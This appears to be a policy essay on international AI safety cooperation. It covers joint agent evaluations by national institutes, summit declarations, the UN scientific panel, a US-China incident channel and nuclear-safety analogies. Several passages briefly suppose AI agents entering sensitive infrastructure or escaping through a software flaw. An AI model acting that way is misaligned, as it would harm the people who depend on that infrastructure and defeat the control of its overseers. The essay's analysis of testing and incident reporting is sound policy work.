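Britain led the cybersecurity part, in which three institutes ran two openly available models on 119 hacking puzzles to see which test settings change the score. Doubling the text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no additional successes. Faults in the test environment mattered more, appearing in 13 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 40 per cent of the other's. The instructions for one puzzle referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

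The institutes learned mostly about their own tests. The models were ordinary ones from 2025 or earlier, so their scores don't show how the agents of late 2026 would perform. Seah and colleagues did not intend the scores as a ranking and withheld the models' names.

Members shared the work unevenly. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, coded what each member did in all three exercises and found that the institutes that led the exercises also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya designed tasks but has no record of running a model in any exercise. Canada has no such record either, so national wealth does not explain the division. Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise published after July 2025.

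### Did the governments retreat?

At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused, for different reasons. The American vice-president, J. D. Vance, warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government complained that the text was vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Since Britain objected that the declaration did too little, it is odd to count its refusal as a retreat from safety.

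A year later, the United States signed the declaration at the New Delhi summit. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that 86 countries, including China, and two international organisations signed it, and that it contains no concrete commitments. The day before, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *UN Touts Panel for 'Human Control' of AI at Global Summit*). The United States could still sign because the declaration governs nothing. By the same reasoning, the other signatories had lost very little when it refused to sign in Paris.

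In February 2025 Britain also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on dangers such as chemical weapons and cyber-attacks, not on bias or free speech. In June the US Commerce Department turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose tasks included assessing rivals' AI systems and opposing foreign rules that burden American companies. That December the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a sharper focus on the science of testing.

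None of this is spillback, because level had almost no room to fall. The network's members had promised only to cooperate where they thought it appropriate. The best evidence of a real retreat comes from the network's practice rather than from names. The United States stayed out of the July 2025 exercise, and the network has published no joint test since. But the United States is still a member, and the members met again in Seoul in 2026. If the joint tests have stopped for good, that would be another fall in level alone, an outcome Schmitter did not name.

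Muddle-about, a longer agenda with less commitment behind it, suits the summits better. In Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to publish how they would handle severe risks, and governments promised to work on thresholds for intolerable risk. The New Delhi agenda was far wider. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) lists seven pillars, all voluntary. However, the 2024 promises were voluntary too, so calling their absence in New Delhi a fall in the level of commitment stretches the term.

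"Change of subject" best describes the summits, and probably the institutes as well. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes New Delhi as a decisive shift from theoretical hazards to spreading the benefits of AI. Schmitter's plane cannot show this shift because it records how many subjects governments handle, not which ones. If a summit replaces an hour on dangerous capabilities with an hour on farming, its scope stays the same. Someone worried about losing control of AI would consider that a serious loss, while an Indian official might reasonably call it an overdue correction. The Geneva summit will have two priorities, prosperity for all and the trustworthy and safe use of AI, so safety is still on the agenda but is no longer the only subject.

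### Washington and the United Nations

The United States has objected most sharply at the UN. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the members of the scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against (AP, 2026). China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel an overreach and said her country would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence. She also criticised how the UN had chosen the members.

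The panel has no authority over governments, so they cede nothing to it. It collects evidence, which they may ignore. Lovelace's objection makes more sense as a prediction about what the panel will lead to. If governments accept a common account of the risks, they may find it harder to refuse common rules, and officials who assess risks may soon propose ways to limit them. Haas expected much the same of technical bodies, though he hoped for it and Lovelace objects to it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) gives the prediction some support, arguing that scientific assessments of climate and biodiversity spurred collective action when they kept both their credibility and the trust of governments.

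The United States voted against the panel seven months before it agreed to an AI dialogue and an incident channel with China. It seems to object more to a forum in which it has one vote among 193 than to discussing AI risks with a rival. The vote therefore reduces American support for one kind of cooperation but is weak evidence about American support for other kinds.

### What shared methods can do without authority

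Judging these bodies by their powers may miss what is useful about them. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, a think tank, told AFP in New Delhi that governing a powerful technology usually begins with shared language about which risks matter and what thresholds are unacceptable. The network's members are working on something like this. In 2026 they finished their first guidance for outside evaluators, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. The guidance covers how to choose a test that suits the question, keep settings and scoring comparable, get a model to show its full ability, and keep records that let others find mistakes.

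The July 2025 results show why this matters. Suppose two governments agreed that no company may sell an agent unless it passes half of the fraud and leakage tasks. By the Canadian team's count, the larger model passed 57 per cent in English and 47 per cent in Farsi, so a government testing in English could approve it and one testing in Farsi could ban it under the same rule. The French team's chapter of the same report gives the English figure as 60 per cent. With only 156 tasks, chance can move a score near 50 per cent by about eight points in either direction. Until somebody fixes these problems, the parties to an agreement limiting what AI systems may do would often have grounds to accuse each other of cheating.

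Methods can also spread beyond a body's members. The United States took no part in the July exercise, but the institutes used its centre's version of one of the hacking benchmarks, which anyone can download. China took no part either, but 31 of the fraud and leakage tasks came from Agent-SafetyBench, a public collection by researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The institutes also tested the agents in Mandarin. A Chinese laboratory could adopt the network's guidance without its government signing an agreement.

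Finlay supports the case for shared foundations with the example of civil aviation, where countries set up a UN agency, ICAO, in 1944 and accidents later declined dramatically. The comparison is of limited help because ICAO rests on a treaty. Countries must report where their rules depart from its standards, and they need not recognise the certificates of a country that falls below them. An airline can therefore lose routes if its government ignores the standards, whereas a company that ignores the network's guidance loses nothing unless a regulator or a large customer requires compliance. Voluntary standards do sometimes become requirements in this way, but that decision is made by people outside the body that wrote them.

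The larger difficulty is that the two leading AI powers are not developing their methods together. China has begun its own state-led safety benchmark. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that it will address concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Data leaks overlap with what the network tested in 2025, but the benchmark may not cover hacking ability or fraud at all. If China joined the network, that would not necessarily solve the problem. If Adan and colleagues are right that the institutes in charge set the methods and run the models, China would have to accept the role of annotator or insist on leading an exercise. It is hard to imagine Beijing accepting the first or Washington the second. The exchange of testing practice that Bessent expected from the bilateral dialogue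 would avoid the question of who leads, but its results would reach the other institutes only if both governments chose to publish them.

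## Is cooperation worth having if it stays separate from the race?

Cooperation can work well for decades without expanding. Neofunctionalists paid little attention to such cases because they measured success by growth. By this standard, a commission that sends accurate flood warnings for forty years but never takes on a second task has failed, even though people living beside the river benefit from the warnings.

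Haas, following Schmitter, pointed out that scholars often mistook an organisation's success for progress towards integration. It is just as easy to conclude, wrongly, that an organisation is useless because integration has not followed.

Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 2 per cent chance each year that the United States or China mistakes an AI accident for an attack and retaliates. If an incident channel halves that chance, the risk of at least one such retaliation in ten years falls from about 18 per cent to about 10. The channel would be well worth having even if it never led to a limit on anything. Most disagreement about narrow AI cooperation is instead about whether it will survive political quarrels, whether it can lead to limits or makes them less likely, and how much a rival learns from it.

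### Does separation protect it?

The main argument for keeping AI safety apart from the wider contest is the risk of accidents. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, imagines AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not attacking, and calls a hotline a step in the right direction.

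Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that incidents could be accidents during AI research or deliberate attacks using AI. A warning helps only if the government receiving it can tell which has happened, but a government that had launched an attack might also call it an accident. The government giving the warning would therefore have to offer something an attacker would not, such as shutting down the AI agent at once and handing over its logs.

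An incident channel is most useful when relations are bad, but that is also when governments are most tempted to cut it. Keeping it separate from disputes over chips or Taiwan is meant to remove that temptation. The best evidence that this can work is the 1972 naval agreement, whose reviews continued through some of the worst years of the late Cold War. Paul Triolo told VOA that an AI incident channel could also remain useful in tense periods, but that whether it lasted would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

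Nuclear security, which means keeping nuclear material away from thieves and terrorists, is a discouraging comparison. American and Chinese interests probably coincide as closely here as on any subject, and in 2016 the two countries jointly opened a centre for it outside Beijing. NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, reports that strategic competition has since derailed official engagement (NTI 2026). Simon Thorpe, writing for NTI, says that any diplomatic event between the two countries can become a battlefield, even one on an unrelated topic. Experts from both sides still meet unofficially, most recently at the centre in July 2026, but they cannot commit their governments to anything.

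An uncontroversial subject is therefore not enough to protect cooperation. In the naval case, both sides also stood to lose if the rules lapsed. The AI dialogue may be more exposed than nuclear security was, because it takes place within the trade talks.

### Can it restrain a race that it leaves alone?

A sceptic in Hoffmann's tradition could accept that separation protects cooperation and still think it gives up too much. If governments tolerate a joint task because it does not affect their power, the task cannot limit their power either. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, comes close to this view. According to VOA, he thinks the limited results of September 2026 may already be near the most the relationship can accommodate. He said the United States leads in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A limit would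 take away either the leader's advantage or the follower's chance to overtake, so at least one of them would have reason to refuse.

Kyle Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future. He also thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to approve talks. If so, the talks depend on the same lead that limits on AI would threaten. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times.

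Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to restrict a capability as a trap. Four people who attended the 2024 Geneva talks told the newspaper that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic.

Still, McGuire's judgement about what the relationship can bear could be out of date within months. In the same article, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on AI governance. Four months later the two governments had opened a formal dialogue. Mehta may well have been right about opinion in May, however, and a dialogue is far short of a limit.

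Narrow talks can also affect what each country does at home. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal is a conversation about how each side sees the risks and what it can do within its own system to reduce them. McGuire himself thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build confidence. A government that learned of a danger this way might tighten its own rules without signing an agreement.

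Technical work has also helped bring an agreed limit into force. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) cites the Joint Verification Experiment, in which Americans and Soviets worked together on ways to verify nuclear tests. The two countries had signed a treaty in 1974 that capped underground tests at 150 kilotons but had not ratified it, partly because the United States doubted that it could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. In 1988 scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site, and the treaty took effect in 1990. The experiment removed an obstacle to the treaty, but it did not create the leaders' willingness to accept a limit, because they had already agreed on one in 1974.

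The history of the European Union also supports both sides of this dispute, because separation from high politics helped European cooperation grow but limited what it could become. Schmitter writes that integration in Western Europe was easier partly because another organisation took care of external security. Governments could pool their economies without first settling who would defend them. But he adds that leaving security out deprived the Union of military mobilisation and central taxation, which had concentrated power in earlier states.

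### Could it take the place of restraint?

A harsher criticism is that narrow cooperation does damage by making a race look managed. Alva Myrdal, who led Sweden's delegation at the Geneva disarmament talks, argued in *The Game of Disarmament* (1976) that the superpowers used partial agreements on nuclear weapons to give an impression of progress while they went on arming. The 1963 test ban, for example, ended American and Soviet tests in the atmosphere, and with them most of the fallout that had alarmed the public, but it allowed testing underground. Both countries carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

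Official statements about AI raise a similar suspicion. Bessent said in November 2026 that the two countries needed to show how to "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership". An incident channel suits that message well because it is visible and takes no capability away from either side.

In the invented example, the channel reduced the ten-year risk from about 18 per cent to about 10. Suppose that a limit on the most dangerous systems would have reduced it to 5, but that governments drop the idea once they have a channel. Whether the channel does more harm than good then depends on how likely the limit was without it. If the limit had an even chance, the expected risk without the channel was between 11 and 12 per cent, so the channel is still a slight improvement. It does more harm than good only if the limit's chance was better than about two in three.

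None of the experts quoted above thinks a limit between the United States and China is anywhere near that likely, which is a good reason to doubt that the channel is doing harm now. But this may change soon, because a serious accident could suddenly make a limit seem possible, and a government opposed to one could then cite the channel as proof that it had already acted.

It is hard to tell whether cooperation is too weak to restrain the race or is replacing restraint, because in both cases narrow talks continue and no limits follow. If cooperation is only too weak, support for limits should be about the same with or without it, whereas if it is replacing restraint, support should fall when governments announce a channel for talks and recover if the channel lapses.

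Researchers could test this on the public by telling a random half of a sample about the incident channel and then asking everyone whether the two countries should limit their most powerful systems. Suppose 60 per cent of those not told about the channel say yes. If about 60 per cent of the others also say yes, that would suggest the channel is harmless but weak. If only 45 per cent do, that would suggest people see it as a substitute for such limits.

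Governments matter more here than survey respondents, but what they say is poor evidence, because a government that never wanted a limit might also use the channel as an excuse. Better evidence would be officials or legislators who backed a limit before the channel opened, then stopped supporting it and gave the channel as their reason.

The 2025 lull in AI talks offers a rough test. If the talks had been holding back demands for restraint, those demands should have grown when the talks stopped. Sullivan recalls urging the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but says its view was "far more laissez-faire". By his account, this changed only in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model was causing alarm. This fits the view that the talks had little effect better than the view that they substituted for restraint. The evidence is weak, though, because the president changed just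 as the talks lapsed.

### What might a rival learn?

Critics also worry that cooperation will benefit China more than the United States. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, told the Los Angeles Times that Washington should keep its expectations "clear-eyed". The newspaper notes that Washington now regrets parts of earlier deals because it thinks they put American companies at a disadvantage. Those deals include China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the Obama administration's cybersecurity agreements.

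Nuclear technology offers a closer parallel. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that when cooperation began, China was a latecomer and eager to learn, while the United States was pre-eminent. New Paradigms Forum's *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China* argues that China built its nuclear industry in considerable part by systematically acquiring foreign technology, including through lawful trade, and that Chinese officials put expansion ahead of safety. If both claims are right, China learned to build reactors much faster than it developed the habits needed to run them safely. That is a reason to choose subjects for cooperation carefully, but hardly a reason to withhold safety knowledge.

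Refusing to talk would not stop technology from spreading. In an April 2026 memo, the White House accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. It did not accuse Beijing of endorsing this. Such distillation requires access to an American company's product but no dialogue between governments.

Cooperation can also benefit both sides. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of Microsoft Research Asia, which Microsoft set up in China in 1998. Joint ventures like it significantly boosted China's technology industry. But in 2015 a team at the laboratory introduced deep residual networks, which made it practical to train much deeper neural networks and benefited AI developers everywhere.

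### Which subjects give least away?

Bucknall and colleagues asked what rivals would risk by working together on technical AI safety. They assessed four areas of work against four dangers. Joint work might advance AI capabilities everywhere, or help the rival in particular. It might expose secrets about something other than AI, such as the weak points of a power grid. It might also let the rival do harm directly, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software.

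| Area | Example | A danger they identify | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking a claim about how much computing power went into training a model | Inspectors may learn about a data centre's security, or one side may plant a flaw that lets it fake compliance. | Develop the tools openly and pay outsiders who find flaws. |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A government may push for standards that favour its own companies. | Keep to established knowledge and less sensitive topics. |
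| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | The rival may use it to build something harmful. | Add safeguards, or share only general testing software. |
| Evaluation | Testing whether a model can hack | Methods that bring out a model's full ability may also help the rival improve its own. | Test for less sensitive problems, such as false or biased content. |

Their example of the danger in evaluation is the instruction to "think step by step". It made language models much better at many tasks, so anyone who learned it as a testing technique could use it to improve a product.

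Bucknall and colleagues conclude that it is easier for rivals to cooperate on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluation, though they do not advise rivals to avoid infrastructure and evaluation. Verification carries less risk partly because it can be limited to confirming claims that both sides already know about. They compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew unarmed aircraft over each other's territory. The planes could carry only certified sensors with a resolution fixed in advance, so countries saw roughly what they had agreed to show each other.

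These conclusions rest on argument and examples, with no data on how often joint research has leaked anything. Bucknall and colleagues also chose not to compare the benefits of the four areas, so an area can look suitable because little of consequence happens in it. That concern is fair for protocols but applies much less to verification, because a limit on AI training would probably require a way to check how much computing power each side uses. Rivals could develop such methods before agreeing on a limit, though Bucknall and colleagues describe the existing proposals as at an early stage and warn that hardware checks could require sensitive knowledge of each other's chips.

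Of the 2026 plans, agreeing on what counts as an incident belongs under protocols. The exchange of testing practice that Bessent expects is closer to evaluation, so its risk depends on how much detail the two sides share. An incident channel would carry more risk than the definition it relies on, because a report that an agent escaped through a particular software flaw also reveals the flaw to the rival. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asks whether a stolen model would count as an incident. Washington would be unlikely to report a theft through the channel if it suspected that the thief was Chinese.

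### Sharing nuclear safety with rivals

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied a similar dilemma in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). A country that leads in nuclear safety has a reason to help its rivals, because an accident or an unauthorised launch abroad could be disastrous for it too. But explaining how to make a weapon safe can reveal how it works. Ding compares four cases in which American officials considered giving such help: the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, China in the 1990s, Pakistan around 2000, and Russia from the mid-1990s.

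In the Soviet case, the United States shared the basic designs of permissive action links, coded locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. According to Bucknall and colleagues, both sides saw the benefit, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away sensitive weapons information. Good relations cannot explain the sharing, because it happened in the years of the Berlin Wall and the Cuban missile crisis.

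Later safety systems were more complicated and more closely tied to the design of the weapon. Engineers cannot pass on knowledge of these systems in a speech or a drawing, because much of it comes from practice. Specialists from both countries have to work together long enough to learn what they can safely disclose and whether to believe what they hear. After the Soviet collapse, American and Russian weapons laboratories built that kind of relationship, and the United States shared more advanced methods with Russia. It withheld those methods from China and Pakistan, with which it had no comparable relationship. Ding concludes that sharing simple safety technology requires little trust, while sharing complex technology depends on sustained cooperation between technical experts.

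The Soviet case is strong evidence for the first half of that conclusion, but the second half is harder to establish with so few cases. In the 1990s the United States was on unusually good terms with Russia and was paying to secure Russian weapons, while suspicion of Chinese espionage was growing. Political relations could have led to both the contacts between laboratories and the decision to share. Success at sharing also does not imply restraint, since the coded locks made Soviet weapons harder to misuse but did not reduce their number.

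RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws two lessons from the same history. The first is that contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation. The second is that the United States should take care not to advance Chinese AI while making it safer, so it may do better to avoid technical matters and concentrate on risk management protocols or incident reporting. The second lesson is in tension with the first, because experts who never discuss technical matters are unlikely to build the relationship that Ding thinks complex safety work requires.

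An incident channel might ease this conflict, depending on who runs it. Diplomats who only pass on messages would reveal little and learn little about the other side's methods. Triolo expects the channel to need technical staff, and after a real incident they would have to discuss what failed and how to stop it. They would then have a limited reason to work together, and both governments could see whether the other side's explanations turned out to be true.
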